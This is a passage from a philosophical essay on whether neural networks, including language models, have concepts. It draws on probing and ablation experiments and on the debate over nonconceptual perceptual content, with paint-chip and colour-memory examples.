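The data were synthetic pictures in 18 classes with made-up names and 1,000 training pictures per class. Every class combined a layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), a shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and an edge (clean or fuzzy). A "dax", for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. Some of these differences were fine-grained. When 150 people sorted new pictures after seeing three examples of each class, the majority answer was right 63% of the time, and people often confused clean edges with fuzzy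 ones, which the networks could tell apart well.

Lovering and Pavlick tested five image networks. Three were pretrained: a residual network trained on ImageNet photographs, and two networks from CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. The other two, a residual network and a small convolutional network, learned only from the new pictures. Linear classifiers predicted the class from each network's final activations, and separate linear probes detected the parts, such as "oval".

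The tests went as follows:

- Grounding. The answers had to follow the features that define a class, on pictures that were otherwise identical. The networks were right about 98% of the time. When 99% of the training pictures in each class shared a colour, the networks with previous training still scored about 75% on pictures that broke the pattern, where guessing would score 5.6%.
- The same type in every context. A probe might learn to detect layout from clean-edged ovals only, and then have to detect it in classes it had never seen. Accuracy was about 75%, well above chance, and it rose when the probe learned from more classes.
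- Modularity. Lovering and Pavlick removed the direction that best separated the layouts from the activations. The layout probe then had to fail while the probes for shape and edge kept working. The networks mostly passed, though less consistently when the probes had learned from few classes.
- Causation. After the same removal, the classifier that named the class should no longer have been able to tell a dax from a class that differed only in layout. All five networks failed. The classifier still got the layout right far more often than chance, and removing more directions damaged its answers about everything.

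A network could pass the modularity test and fail the causal one if its activations encode the layout twice and the probe uses one copy while the classifier uses the other. Deleting the probe's copy would then make the probe fail without changing the classifier's answers. Lovering and Pavlick similarly suggest that a network might represent "oval" and "horizontal" but also have a separate symbol for the combination, and that only this symbol determines the name.

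They also looked at earlier layers, in case the networks used the parts there to build the whole. The parts became decodable before the classes, but for most of the networks, mistakes about the parts of a picture were a poor predictor of mistakes in naming it until the final layer.

The removal method may also be at fault. It deletes only information that a linear classifier can read, and the main results come from deleting a single direction. Lovering and Pavlick accept that they can't tell whether the flaw is in the network or the tool. For the three pretrained networks, the researchers had also trained the classifier that named the class, so the test is weak evidence of what the network itself would do with the information. The combinations were also very simple. The order of a dax's properties (oval, horizontal and clean-edged) doesn't matter, whereas a thinker has to distinguish John's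 loving Mary from Mary's loving John.

### What later work on composition has changed

The causal failure no longer looks typical of neural networks. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe an experiment by Lasri and colleagues in which erasing the information about whether a subject was singular or plural directly impaired a language model's ability to make the verb agree. The edits to Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count also changed its behaviour in the expected way, and other researchers have swapped one country for another inside a model across many questions.

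Language models can also keep track of which things go together. If a text says that Ann lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome, adding up vectors for the four names would lose who lives where. Feng and Steinhardt found that language models can keep this information by using tags, adding one vector to both Ann and Paris and a different vector to both Bob and Rome. This goes beyond the unordered combinations in Lovering and Pavlick's pictures.

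The results on new combinations are more mixed. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers score almost perfectly on artificial tests that put familiar words in new places within familiar structures. In 2022, the models failed almost completely when the structure itself was new, such as a phrase nested more deeply than any in training. Later work traced part of this failure to quirks of the tests, and the models did considerably better once researchers removed those quirks.

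In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented languages. It matched human accuracy on new instructions and made similar kinds of errors. Critics have since found that it fails on trivial variations and on instructions that require more repetitions than its training examples did.

These studies make it hard to deny that networks can combine representations, but they don't show that any particular direction can be combined with others. A language model may freely combine its representations of "41", "character" and "line" in sentences, but never use the encoding that controls its line breaks in those combinations. The model could then think about 41-character lines in general but be unable to use that encoding to think that the current line is 41 characters long.

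### Whether the constraint asks too much

People don't recombine their concepts perfectly either. In an example from Clapp and Duhau, most people know roughly what would make "Obama passed the health care bill" true, but few have any idea what would make "The health care bill passed Obama" true, though it is grammatical. If having a concept required being able to recombine it in every way, people might have very few concepts.

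Evans seems to have seen the problem, since he conceded that the constraint might be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms". *The generality of particular thought* argues for a weaker version, on which someone who can think that a is F must be able to think of a as having some reasonable range of other properties, and of other things as being F. Treating the constraint as an ideal rules nothing out until someone decides how far short of it a thinker may fall, and the weaker version still needs someone to decide what range is reasonable.

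Treating recombination as a matter of degree is more useful, because researchers can then list the tasks that use a given encoding without having to decide when it becomes a concept. But the reason for a gap in that list matters as well as its size. Adults who compare 50 dots with 51 are often wrong, but more trials reveal that they have the ability. People puzzled by "the bill that passed Obama" can usually invent a story in which the sentence makes sense. More trials would make no difference for the colour network, because only the tray step reads the network's second number.

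According to Millière and Buckner, the dispute over Lake and Baroni's model depends on whether networks should be compared with an ideal symbolic system or with actual people. Patchy performance by itself counts against a network only if it also counts against people. Critics have a better case when a network fails in a way people don't, for example if it can follow an instruction to do something three times but not an instruction to do it six times.

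None of these readings requires speech. People seem to have concepts they have no word for and can't easily express, and the children who added up hidden dots did not need number words. A network that produces no language could meet the requirement through its behaviour. The colour network would come much closer if it could also use the number that sorts its chips to choose which of three chips was nearest to shade B, mix paint to match, and pick out chips by shade and size together. Speech isn't sufficient either, since a model that had learned "this line has 41 characters" as one fixed response would be in the same position as the traveller with the phrase book.

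## The view that fine distinctions are represented without concepts

On the stricter view, a system that can use a fine difference in only one way may lack a concept of it. The system may still represent the difference, meaning that its state can be right or wrong about the world. Nonconceptualists think that much of human perception represents the world in this way, without concepts. Gareth Evans started the modern debate in *The Varieties of Reference* by asking whether people really have "as many colour concepts as there are shades of colour" that they can tell apart, and he clearly thought that they do not.

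### The argument from fineness of grain

The usual example, which *Nonconceptual Mental Content* also uses, is a pair of paint chips in two very similar reds, red27 and red29. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Someone with no training in colour can see that the chips differ.
2. Her experience of the first chip therefore represents a specific shade, red27, and would be inaccurate if the chip were red29.
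3. A correct description of what the experience represents has to use the concept red27.
4. She has no such concept. She can judge only that each chip is red.
5. She can therefore be in a state that represents something for which she lacks the concept, so the content of her experience is nonconceptual.

McDowell rejects step 4 because he thinks she has the concept "that shade". Whether she has a more general concept of red27 depends on what having a concept requires. Kelly suggests in *What Makes Perceptual Content Non-conceptual?* that it might require consistent classification. If someone looked at the same table ten times in good conditions and only sometimes classified it as a table, we would doubt that they had the concept of a table. Telling two shades apart is much easier than classifying each one the same way every time.

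Step 2 is the difficult step for a neural network. A probe that separates two activations does not show that either activation could misrepresent anything. For instance, the colour network's second number could not misrepresent the shade when nothing in the network used that number. Nonconceptualism therefore does not apply to every distinction a probe can decode.

Line length raises a different problem, because describing a 41-character line requires the concepts 41, character and line, and a language model that has any concepts probably has these. Step 4 would then fail. *Yes, We Can* (2015) avoids this problem by defining a state as nonconceptual if a subject can be in it without exercising all the concepts needed to specify its content. A subject that has those concepts can still be in such a state, so the encoding that controls a model's line breaks could be nonconceptual even if the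 model can describe 41-character lines.

### Peacocke on ways of perceiving, and Heck on specific shades

Christopher Peacocke gave the most detailed account of nonconceptual content. On his account, a way of filling the space around a perceiver specifies, for each point, whether there is a surface there and, if so, its orientation, solidity, hue, brightness and saturation. The content of an experience is the set of all the ways of filling that space that would make the experience accurate. A perceiver can have an experience with this content without having a concept of hue or orientation.

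Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, adds that people perceive a property in a particular way. The same figure can look like a square or a diamond, depending on whether the perceiver sees it as symmetrical about the bisectors of its sides or of its angles. A listener with no musical training can hear the interval from middle C to the F sharp above it in two ways, which musicians call an augmented fourth and a diminished fifth. Michael Tye, another nonconceptualist, thinks these "ways" are unnecessary because the experience could instead represent a further property of the figure, such as being tilted or upright.

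Peacocke also gives an argument from learning that does not depend on how fine-grained experience is. A child who learns from examples what a pyramid is must have an experience that gives her good reason to apply the concept. If that experience already contained the concept, she would need to have the concept before she learned it. A conceptualist could reply that the experience contains only simpler concepts, such as triangle, but the same question then arises about how she learned those.

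Heck, in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, thinks that Evans's point was more about how specific the shades people see are than about how many there are. Colour concepts group similar shades together, but an object always looks some particular shade. Heck suspects that, strictly speaking, nothing ever looks blue. The sky and the sea each look a specific shade, and the mind groups them as blue only at a later stage. Similarly, someone may see all six coasters on a table but have to count them to know that there are six.

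Another of Heck's examples is a grid of 100 patches in various shades of blue. Suppose the patches in two opposite corners are the same shade, and the viewer's experience represents them as the same. The viewer may still be unable to say whether they match. Beliefs seem different, because anyone who believes that their laptop and their car are both grey can tell, just by thinking, that they believe the same thing of both. Heck takes this difference as a sign that seeing the two patches does not involve applying one concept twice.

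### Analog and digital coding

Fred Dretske described the difference between perception and belief in terms of information. A representation carries the information that something is F in digital form if it carries no further information about that thing, apart from what follows from its being F. If it carries anything more, it carries the information in analog form. Nonconceptualists who follow Dretske hold that perception is analog and belief is digital. (This is not the sense of "analog" in "analog magnitude".)

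In the colour network, the activation for shade B is (2.0, 1.1). It carries in analog form the information that the chip is red, because it also carries information about which red. The output "red" carries the same information in digital form. A language model's activation contains thousands of numbers and may at once carry the current word, the subject of the text and the length of the line. A probe for line length reduces these numbers to a single score and discards the other information. These philosophers associate this step from analog to digital with forming a belief. But the probe performs the step here, so the result doesn't show whether the network ever does.

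Dretske's distinction applies too widely to settle whether a network has a concept. By his definition, an activation carries nearly all its information in analog form, including facts the model can easily reason about, such as which country a sentence mentions. If analog form ruled out concepts, no model would have a concept of France. Someone could reply that the real representation is only the activation's component along one direction, which might carry nothing else. Whether the information is analog or digital would then depend on which part of the activation one examined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content*, Philippe Chuard also warns against inferring nonconceptual content from analog representation.

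Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a language model may represent things in several formats. Some representations are merely nominal, such as the numbers that certain systems assign to tokens, since tokens with neighbouring numbers need not have anything in common. Others have an analogue structure, in which relations among the activations mirror relations among the things they represent. A slightly wrong activation then represents something only slightly different, which limits the damage from noise.

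Mallory reserves the term "structural representation" for cases where the network's computations also use those relations. The attention step can use them because it compares activations from different positions by multiplying them together. Recurrent networks, an older type of language model, compress the text so far into one list of numbers and have no such operation.

Mallory's standard gives a more useful test than Dretske's. In the colour network, the order of the second numbers could match an order among the shades, and a researcher could read the relation between the shades from those numbers. But the network has no step that compares one chip with another, so by Mallory's standard it does not represent that relation. Breaking a line in the right place, by contrast, requires comparing the characters already used with the width available.

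### The argument from infants and animals

Babies and many animals seem to see a brown tree against green grass much as adults do. If they lack the concepts brown, tree and grass, their perceptual states must represent the scene without those concepts. If adults share some of those states, part of adult perception is nonconceptual too. Peacocke now considers this argument the most important motivation for the view.

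In an experiment by Renée Baillargeon, babies watched a screen swing through 180 degrees until they lost interest. They then looked longer when it seemed to swing through an object placed behind it. The obvious explanation is that they represented the hidden object and expected it to block the screen. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke concluded from results like this that babies have a concept of an object. Nonconceptualists can reply that the system responsible works only on a narrow range of problems, so it fails Evans's generality constraint. But if being able to pick something out and act on it were enough for having a concept, the babies would have one, and the experiment would not be evidence for nonconceptual content.

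McDowell accepts that animals are sensitive to their surroundings but denies that they have experiences with content in the same sense as adult humans. Peacocke finds this hard to believe, partly because the brain structures involved are so similar. Kelly thinks that intuitions about animals don't support either side, because someone already convinced that perception requires concepts can conclude either that animals have concepts or that their perception differs from ours.

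The last step of the argument, from animals to adults, is not much help with neural networks, which lack the shared biology that makes the step plausible. The earlier steps could still apply to a network if its behaviour is hard to explain without assuming that it represents something and it fails a reasonable test for having the concept. Such a network might have no concepts at all. Peacocke once argued that nothing can have nonconceptual content without having at least some concepts. José Luis Bermúdez disagreed, and Peacocke later came to agree with him.

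Peacocke's account also suggests a test. An animal may lack the concept of a straight line if it can tell that three objects are in line only by looking or by consulting its mental map of the area. A child who checks with a ruler has grasped that the same relation can show up in other ways. Someone with the concept could, in principle, accept any number of kinds of evidence for it. A model with the concept of a 41-character line should likewise be able to use evidence from outside its line-breaking routine, such as the sum of the word lengths.

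### States inside a processing system

The closest human parallel to a decoded activation is a state inside a processing system, which philosophers call subpersonal because it belongs to a part of the person's mind rather than to the person. In David Marr's theory of vision, for example, the visual system finds edges by using zero-crossings. If the brightness at six neighbouring points is 10, 10, 12, 18, 20 and 20, it rises from each point to the next by 0, 2, 6, 2 and 0, and those rises change by 2, 4, −4 and −2. The switch from 4 to −4 is a zero-crossing, and it marks where brightness rises fastest. Nearly everyone who can see has states that register zero-crossings, but few people have the concept of a zero-crossing.

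Linguists similarly credit speakers with tacit knowledge of grammatical rules that most speakers could not state or even understand. Being unconscious does not by itself make these states nonconceptual, since people believe that the earth goes round the sun even when they are not thinking about it, and that belief requires the concept of the sun. But the belief can also combine with other beliefs to support new conclusions. Philosophers call states that cannot do this, such as tacit rules of grammar and states that register zero-crossings, inferentially insulated.

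Athanassios Raftopoulos and Vincent Müller hold that content is nonconceptual if and only if the person's beliefs and other knowledge cannot affect the process that produces it. Toribio objects, in *Nonconceptualism and the Cognitive Impenetrability of Early Vision*, that this confuses what influences a state with which concepts someone must have to be in it, and that only the latter determines whether the state is nonconceptual.

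Concepts can help to cause an experience that someone could also have without them. In an experiment by Hansen and colleagues, people adjusted the colour of a banana in a picture until it looked grey to them, and they made it slightly blue. When the banana really was grey, it still looked yellowish. Their knowledge of bananas had apparently altered the experience, but someone who had never heard of a banana could have the same experience of a yellowish patch.

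Some philosophers doubt that subpersonal states represent anything. McDowell thinks they have content only in an "as if" sense, much as people say a thermostat "wants" the room to be warm. This view conflicts with the practice of cognitive scientists, whose explanations of vision and language depend on what such states represent.

### What "cut off" would mean in a network

In a person, beliefs and early vision appear to be separate systems. A language model has no obvious equivalent, because all its layers read from and write to the same residual stream. Whether an encoding of line length is cut off from the rest of the model therefore depends on which later steps read it, not just on where it is. It is cut off if only the steps that break lines read it.

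The order of the layers limits where an encoding can be used. What the twentieth layer writes can affect later layers, at the same position and at later ones, but it cannot reach the first nineteen layers unless the model turns it into words, which then come back as input. An encoding that appears late may therefore be unavailable for most of the model's processing until the model has put it into words.

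Researchers can test separately for influence in each direction:

- To see whether other information affects the encoding, they could tell a model that a 40-character line has 60 characters and check whether the encoded count changes. This is the kind of isolation that Raftopoulos and Müller have in mind.
- To see whether the encoding affects other processes, they could change the encoded count and then ask the model how long the line is, whether it is longer than the previous one, or whether it would fit on a narrower page. If only the line breaks changed, the encoding would be cut off in the way that tacit rules of grammar are.

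The second test matters more for whether the network has a concept, because a state can support inferences even if no belief can alter it. In the earlier experiment on a Claude model, changing the stated count did not move the line breaks. This result shows separation in only one direction, since it does not show whether changing the encoding behind the line breaks would alter the model's answers.

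The comparison with human vision is limited because further training might teach a network to use an encoding in new tasks, whereas no amount of study lets people notice their own zero-crossings. An encoding that is cut off under a network's current settings need not remain so.

### Nonconceptual states and nonconceptual contents

Heck (2000), in *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"*, distinguished two things that calling a content nonconceptual can mean. On the state view, someone can be in a perceptual state without having the concepts needed to specify its content. On the content view, perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content.

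The argument about red27 directly supports only the state view. Suppose that the content of any state is the set of possible situations in which it would be accurate. An untrained viewer's experience of the first chip could then have the same content as a colour expert's belief that the chip is red27, since both are accurate in exactly the situations where the chip has that shade. The viewer can still have the experience without the concept that the expert needs for the belief. The arguments from animals and from zero-crossings also directly support only the state view.

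Bermúdez replies that if perceptions and beliefs have the same kind of content, as the state view holds, it is unclear why only beliefs require concepts. Saying they play different roles in the mind only raises the question of why one role requires concepts and the other does not. He thinks the natural explanation is that perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content.

Josefa Toribio argues that the state view leads to the content view. A description of what a creature represents has to be faithful to how the world appears to that creature, which depends on what the creature can do. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute conceptual content to a creature that lacks the relevant concepts.

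*Yes, We Can* supports a similar conclusion with the example of Mary Jane, who believes that her neighbour is Peter Parker and that Spiderman is a superhero, but doesn't know that Peter Parker is Spiderman. If the content of her beliefs depended only on which individual they are about, she would be justified in inferring that her neighbour is a superhero. She isn't, so the content must also reflect the concepts she uses. Perception does not require her to use concepts in this way, so there is no such reason to give it the same kind of content.

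Sanhueza Rodríguez (2021), in *Nonconceptualism and content independence*, defends the state view as a claim distinct from the content view, even if it implied the content view. The state view is also compatible with theories on which perception is a direct relation to objects and has no representational content, and Toribio's inference fails for those theories. This independence is less useful for networks, where part of the dispute is whether an activation represents the shade at all.

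Heck gives a different argument for the content view, based on mental maps. People find their way around a city with something like an internal map, whose content is structured differently from that of a belief. Every belief has a negation, but no map is the negation of a map of Boston. Moving one landmark on a map also changes its relation to many others, whereas a list of beliefs would need a separate revision for each relation. Heck argues that visual experience resembles a map in these respects.

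Toribio's *Compositionality, Iconicity, and Perceptual Nonconceptualism* defends this kind of argument and compares it with one from Jerry Fodor. The sentence "John loves Mary" has a fixed set of meaningful parts, which includes "loves Mary" but not "John loves". A picture has no such fixed set, because any part of it is a picture of some part of the scene. Fodor's evidence that the mind uses picture-like representations comes from experiments by George Sperling, who showed people three rows of four letters and digits for 50 milliseconds. They said they could still see nearly all of them but could usually report no more than four. When a tone just after the display disappeared indicated which row to report, they could report almost all of any row.

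Sperling's results resemble those in which a probe finds more in a network than its answers contain, but his tone let people report whichever row the experimenter chose. Every row was therefore available for report, though the information faded before people could report them all. In the colour network, no cue would make the second number available for report, because the naming step never uses it.

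An activation has something in common with both sentences and pictures. The activation (2.6, 1.5) for "dogs jump" is the sum of a direction for each word, but it is also the sum of infinitely many other pairs of vectors. The numbers alone don't determine which division is correct. If later steps in the network always use the "dogs" direction and the "jump" direction separately, this processing gives the activation definite parts, much like those of a sentence. On this approach, the kind of content an activation has depends partly on how the rest of the network uses it.

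### Whether nonconceptual states can justify beliefs

McDowell's main objection is that nonconceptual experience could not give anyone a reason to believe anything. Someone who says they believe a cup is yellow because it looks yellow is giving a reason for the belief, not just a cause. McDowell holds that a thinker must be able to assess whether such reasons are good, and that this is possible only if the experience, like the belief, has conceptual content.

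One response is that experiences justify beliefs by causing them reliably, whether or not the person can examine the connection. Heck rejects this because it gives up the idea that people can reflect on what they see and decide what to believe. Heck argues instead that rational relations can hold between different kinds of content. For example, it is rational to change a mental map when a landmark is not where the map places it, even though the map is not made of concepts.

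Peacocke explains how this could work for perception. Part of having the concept square is being disposed to apply it when a figure looks a certain way, with symmetry about the bisectors of its sides. If the figure is the way it looks, it is a square, so the step from experience to judgement is sound. Someone can examine that step by asking, "Is something's looking that way a reason for judging that it's square?" The question is a conceptual thought, but what "that way" refers to need not be conceptual.

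Bill Brewer objects that people must also recognise their reasons as reasons. Without concepts in the experience, he argues, they could do so only indirectly, by noticing that they are in a certain state and knowing that such states usually accompany true beliefs. Peacocke replies that they don't need this indirect method, because the question about "that way" concerns the figure and how it looks, not the thinker's own mental states.

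These answers set different standards for when a language model's correct statement of a line's length is justified. If reliable causes are enough, the statement could be justified as long as the model's encoding of the length dependably produces the right answer. On Peacocke's account, possessing the concepts in the statement must also involve responding rationally to that encoding. To examine its reason, the model would also need a way to refer to how the line is given to it, as a person does with "that way". McDowell accepts that people can refer to fine detail with such phrases, but concludes that the detail was conceptual all along.

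## The view that "that shade" is already a concept

Someone who doesn't know the word "terracotta" can still point at a tile and think, "I'd like the kitchen to be that colour." In *Mind and World* (1994), John McDowell used thoughts of this kind to answer the argument from fineness of grain. The gap Evans pointed out is large, and *Color-consciousness conceptualism* (Mandik, 2011) cites estimates of about ten million distinguishable colours, against eleven basic colour words in English. McDowell replied that "that shade" can express a concept exactly as fine as the experience, so people have a concept for every shade they see, when they see it.

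Bill Brewer defends the same reply and calls concepts like "that shade" demonstrative concepts. *The Constitution Argument Against Conceptualism* (Abath, 2008) explains that people can apply a general concept such as red without being in contact with anything red, but usually have to perceive a thing to apply a demonstrative concept to it. The noun also matters, because "that shade" and "that shape" refer to different things even if the speaker points at the same tile. Peacocke thinks this is a problem for McDowell. "That shade", "that red" and "that scarlet" express three different concepts, and in a passage that *Kelly and McDowell on Perceptual Content* quotes, Peacocke finds it implausible that only one of them belongs to the experience of a shade of red.

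### Why the concept has to outlast the sample

Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone who says "I know how tall I am!" and puts a hand on top of his head to prove it. The hand would be in the right place whatever his height, so the gesture doesn't show that he knows it. "This chip is that shade" is just as empty if "that shade" only means whatever colour the chip has now. McDowell and Brewer therefore think there must be some distance between a thought and whatever makes it true.

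Kelly (2001), in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, quotes McDowell and Brewer on how they secured this distance. McDowell requires "a recognitional capacity, possibly quite short-lived", which begins with the experience and lets the thinker think about the shade once the sample has gone. Brewer at first agreed that the thinker must be able to use the concept without the sample, however briefly.

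In one of McDowell's examples, someone remembers the colour of a rose and wants her walls painted that shade. She has the shade itself in mind. Someone else might remember only that the rose she saw on a certain day was a pale apricot, and want her walls to be the colour of that rose. She thinks of the shade by description and does not need to remember exactly how it looked.

Kelly doubts that the need for distance justifies the requirement. A person looking at a colour can think that it is darker than an apple and lighter than a red Burgundy, which already seems to satisfy the generality constraint. It is unclear why she must also be able to recognise the colour later.

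### Kelly's re-identification condition

Kelly nevertheless accepts the requirement, for a different reason, and calls it the re-identification condition:

If the content of a person's experience includes a demonstrative concept, then when she has that experience she must be able to reliably identify a later one as having the same content, after an interval without any such experience.

The interval can be very short, provided she notices a break. Her ability must be reliable but need not be perfect, and failures due to distraction or a drug don't count against her. If she lacks the ability, she lacks the concept even while she is looking at the sample.

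To support the condition, Kelly imagines an examiner who shows someone a triangle on the left and a square on the right, and asks whether they are the same shape. She consistently says no. The examiner then shows her the triangle ten times in a row and asks each time whether it is the shape that was on her left. She says yes five times and no five times, although she sees the same thing each time. She may be guessing or hoping to please the examiner, but either way, Kelly thinks her inconsistency shows that, although she can tell the two shapes apart, she doesn't know which shape "that shape" was, and so lacks the concept.

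This test of recognition is flawed because someone who said yes to everything would score ten out of ten. A fair version would include some squares.

Kelly then uses the condition against McDowell, replacing the shapes with two similar greens. Someone comparing two paint chips could always see the difference when they are side by side, but answer at random when shown one alone and asked which it is. The two greens looked different to her, so her experiences of them had different contents. By the re-identification condition, however, she has no demonstrative concept for either. Demonstrative concepts therefore can't account for everything she experiences.

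McDowell accepts that people differ in how long they remember exact shades, but Kelly argues that seeing a colour doesn't guarantee remembering it for any minimum time. For any interval, however short, there could be someone who sees the difference but can't recognise the shade after that interval. McDowell argued that experience must have conceptual content to justify beliefs, so the link between seeing and recognising would have to hold necessarily, not just because everyone happened to have a good enough memory. McDowell could deny that the person in the example really experiences the two greens, but then it would be true by definition that experience is conceptual.

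### Raffman's argument from colour memory

Kelly's argument needs only a possible case, but Diana Raffman had argued in 1995 that actual people are like this. They can clearly distinguish some pairs of colours side by side but not one after the other, even after a very short gap. Hamwi and Landis found in 1955 that most people can reliably judge only a few dozen coloured surfaces to be the same or different when they see them at separate times, even in ideal conditions.

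Abath (2005), in *Nonconceptual Content, Fineness of Grain and Recognitional Capacities*, quotes Raffman's explanation that people recognise something as red by matching it against stored information about how red looks, and that this information is much coarser than the differences they can see. Raffman thinks we evolved to ignore fine differences because remembering every shade would slow our responses.

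Suppose two shades are 3 steps apart on some scale, and each glance gives an estimate that varies around the true value with a standard deviation of 1 step. Someone who sees both shades together will correctly pick the darker one about 98 times in 100. If holding the first shade in memory raises the standard deviation of its estimate to 6 steps, they will be right about 69 times in 100. That is still better than the guessing in Kelly's example, and Kelly admits to not knowing how reliable recognition has to be.

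Mandik sets out Raffman's argument with two blues that people can distinguish only side by side. Someone sees blue1 and, shortly afterwards, blue2:

1. The two shades give her different experiences.
2. To have a concept of blue1 when she sees it, she must be able to remember it when she sees blue2.
3. If experience is conceptual, she can experience blue1 only if she has a concept of it.
4. She can't tell the second shade from the first, so she has not remembered blue1.
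5. She has therefore experienced blue1 without having a concept of it, and experience is not wholly conceptual.

Abath replies that Raffman's stored information belongs to long-term memory, whereas McDowell only needs the shade to stay in short-term memory for a moment. Abath's evidence is that most listeners can easily tell whether two musical tones are the same or a semitone apart, even with six seconds of silence between them. But a semitone is a difference of about 6% in frequency, and people can hear much smaller differences. The result shows that people have short-term memory for pitch, but not that this memory distinguishes pitches as finely as hearing does. Raffman's pairs of colours are a problem for McDowell because people confuse them even after a short gap.

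### Whether having the concept requires recognition

Philippe Chuard rejects the second step. As Mandik reports, Chuard divides the condition into three abilities: identifying something as having a property, identifying something as having it later, and identifying the later property as the same one. Someone can have the first two abilities without the third. A person with amnesia might remember nothing about her own life but still know what triangles are. If an examiner shows her a triangle twice, she can identify it as a triangle each time but can't say the second time that it is the shape she saw before.

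The amnesiac is a good counterexample to the condition as a rule for all concepts, but a less convincing one for demonstrative concepts, because she can identify each new triangle with a general concept she had all along. With "that shade", there may be no such concept to use. Chuard also thinks Kelly's defence of the condition confuses different kinds of concepts. The triangle case may be persuasive partly because of this confusion, since we expect any adult to have the general concept of a triangle.

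Mandik accepts Chuard's counterexample but thinks Raffman's argument does not need the condition, only the generalisation that people remember for a few seconds whatever they have brought under a concept. Someone who turns a page can easily tell whether the first word on the new page is the same as the last word on the old one if they know the language, but would probably do worse with an unfamiliar script. So if people had concepts of the two blues, they should be able to tell them apart after a similar delay.

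Brewer later weakened the condition. Pelling's *Conceptualism and The (Supposed) Non-Transitivity of Colour Indiscriminability* quotes a version that requires the perceiver to keep track of the shade "during a single extended period of observation". If she can follow the shade as she moves the chip around, she has the concept, even if she would lose it after looking away. People can plausibly do this for every shade they can distinguish.

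This condition may be too easy to satisfy. According to *Attention and demonstratives*, which draws on work by Zenon Pylyshyn and Joseph Levine, an early part of the visual system can refer to objects and track them without using concepts. That work is about objects, not shades, but if the same is true of shades, a perceiver could meet Brewer's condition without having a concept.

Pelling raises a different problem, which affects McDowell's condition as well as Brewer's. Suppose people can see a difference of two steps between shades but not a difference of one. Shades 10 and 11 look alike, as do 11 and 12, but 10 and 12 look different. McDowell counts something as having "that shade" if it is indistinguishable from the sample. Shades 10 and 11 would then be the same, as would 11 and 12, but 10 and 12 would differ, which is impossible. But if shades that look alike can differ, nobody could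 tell that a shade was strictly the same one, either after a break or while watching it. Pelling therefore advises McDowell and Brewer to accept Delia Graff's argument that there are no such series, so whenever 10 looks like 11 and 11 looks like 12, 10 also looks like 12.

Mark Textor argues that memory can preserve a thought without any recognition. The usual reason for requiring recognition is that concepts have to support inferences, and an inference takes time. But someone who sees a fine bird fly off can conclude that a fine bird has just gone, whether or not she would know it again. When she thinks "it", she still refers to the bird she saw, because she has retained her original thought. In the same way, even if the person who dropped her paint chips can't find the right one, she can soundly reason, "That shade would suit the hall. It's somewhere in this pile. So the pile contains a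 shade that would suit the hall."

Textor's point removes one reason for the condition but doesn't fully answer Kelly, who thinks a demonstrative concept must relate the thinker closely to the thing itself. Once the chips are on the floor, the buyer's thought may still refer to the shade through memory, even if she no longer remembers how it looked. She would then be closer to the person who remembers only that the rose was apricot than to the one who has its shade in mind.

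Veillet (2012), in *Belief, Re-identification and Fineness of Grain*, argues that the nonconceptualists' argument from fineness of grain fails even if Kelly's condition stands. If the condition stands, some beliefs also represent properties without concepts. For example, someone holding a chip may believe that its exact shade would suit the hall, although she could not recognise that shade a minute later. By Kelly's condition, she has no concept of the shade. The argument was supposed to show how experience differs from belief, and it can't do so if some beliefs are nonconceptual for the same reason. Nonconceptualists could reply that her belief is about the chip, or about a rough range of colours, but they would need a reason for saying this about her belief and not about her experience.

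### Mandik's reply to the memory argument

Mandik defends the idea that experience is conceptual without relying on demonstratives. People can combine the colour concepts they already have, so someone with no concept of vermilion can see a shade as more red than orange. Comparisons are especially useful when two shades are side by side, because one can look darker than the other even to someone with no separate concept for each.

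This lets Mandik reject the first step of Raffman's argument. When the two blues appear separately, the perceiver may see each simply as light blue. When they appear together, she sees one as darker. She then fails to tell them apart after a delay because her experience never represented which light blue she was seeing, so she had nothing more exact to remember. Kelly had considered a similar reply and was not sure how to answer it. On that reply, the perceiver has a single experience of the difference between two greens instead of one experience of each.

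The same chip would then have to look different depending on whether another chip is beside it. That is plausible, since a chip can look grey or bright yellow depending on its surroundings. But Mandik describes an experiment in which surroundings would not explain the failure to recognise a shade. The perceiver sees both blue chips together, then sees them again with their positions swapped. Each chip has the same neighbour both times, yet she may not know whether the darker chip is the same shade as the darker one she saw before.

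Mandik's final version therefore emphasises that experience can be indefinite. It may represent that a chip has some exact shade of light blue without representing which one, much as someone who hears a man's voice next door can believe that a particular man is there without having any particular man in mind. This also fits the fact that people tend to be unsure, after a delay, whether the shades match. If both had looked the same, people should confidently judge them the same.

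Raffman argued against this kind of view by comparing pure and mixed hues. People have exact concepts for a few pure hues, such as a red with no trace of yellow or blue, but only rough ones for mixtures such as dark reddish orange. If experience were only as exact as our concepts, the mixtures should look less definite than the pure hues, but they don't. Mandik replies that we don't notice the difference because we don't apply the concept of being definite to our experiences. This reply is hard to accept, because philosophers who have that concept and look for the difference still don't find it.

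The disagreement is hard to settle in people because someone who fails to match two shades may never have seen the first one exactly or may have forgotten it. Researchers could separate these explanations in a network by testing whether a probe can distinguish the activations for the two shades when each appears alone. If it can, the network had the information at the first viewing and failed to keep it or compare it later. If the probe fails, the network may never have encoded the difference.

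### Heck's objection that experience must come first

Even if people have a demonstrative concept for every shade, those concepts may not make up the content of their experiences. *Nonconceptual Mental Content* describes Heck's objection that people can think "that shade" because they see the shade. If seeing it explains how they get the concept, the concept can't be what gives the experience its content. Levine adds that anyone who pointed before seeing wouldn't know what they were pointing at.

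Brewer replies that the objection assumes a causal explanation, in which the experience comes first and produces the concept. On his view, experiencing a colour sample is the same thing as entertaining a content that includes the concept "that shade", so neither comes before the other. This reply makes the view consistent but gives no reason to believe it, because a nonconceptualist can agree that people who see a shade are always able to think about it.

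Kelly gives the example of a paint chip seen through clearing fog. The chip's colour stays the same, but the way it looks changes. If "that shade" refers to the chip's colour, the concept also stays the same and doesn't capture the change in how the chip looks. Kelly therefore assumes, for the sake of argument, that the phrase refers to the shade as the perceiver experiences it. But as Mandik points out, this explains the concept by means of the experience, and Heck says conceptualists can't accept that order of explanation.

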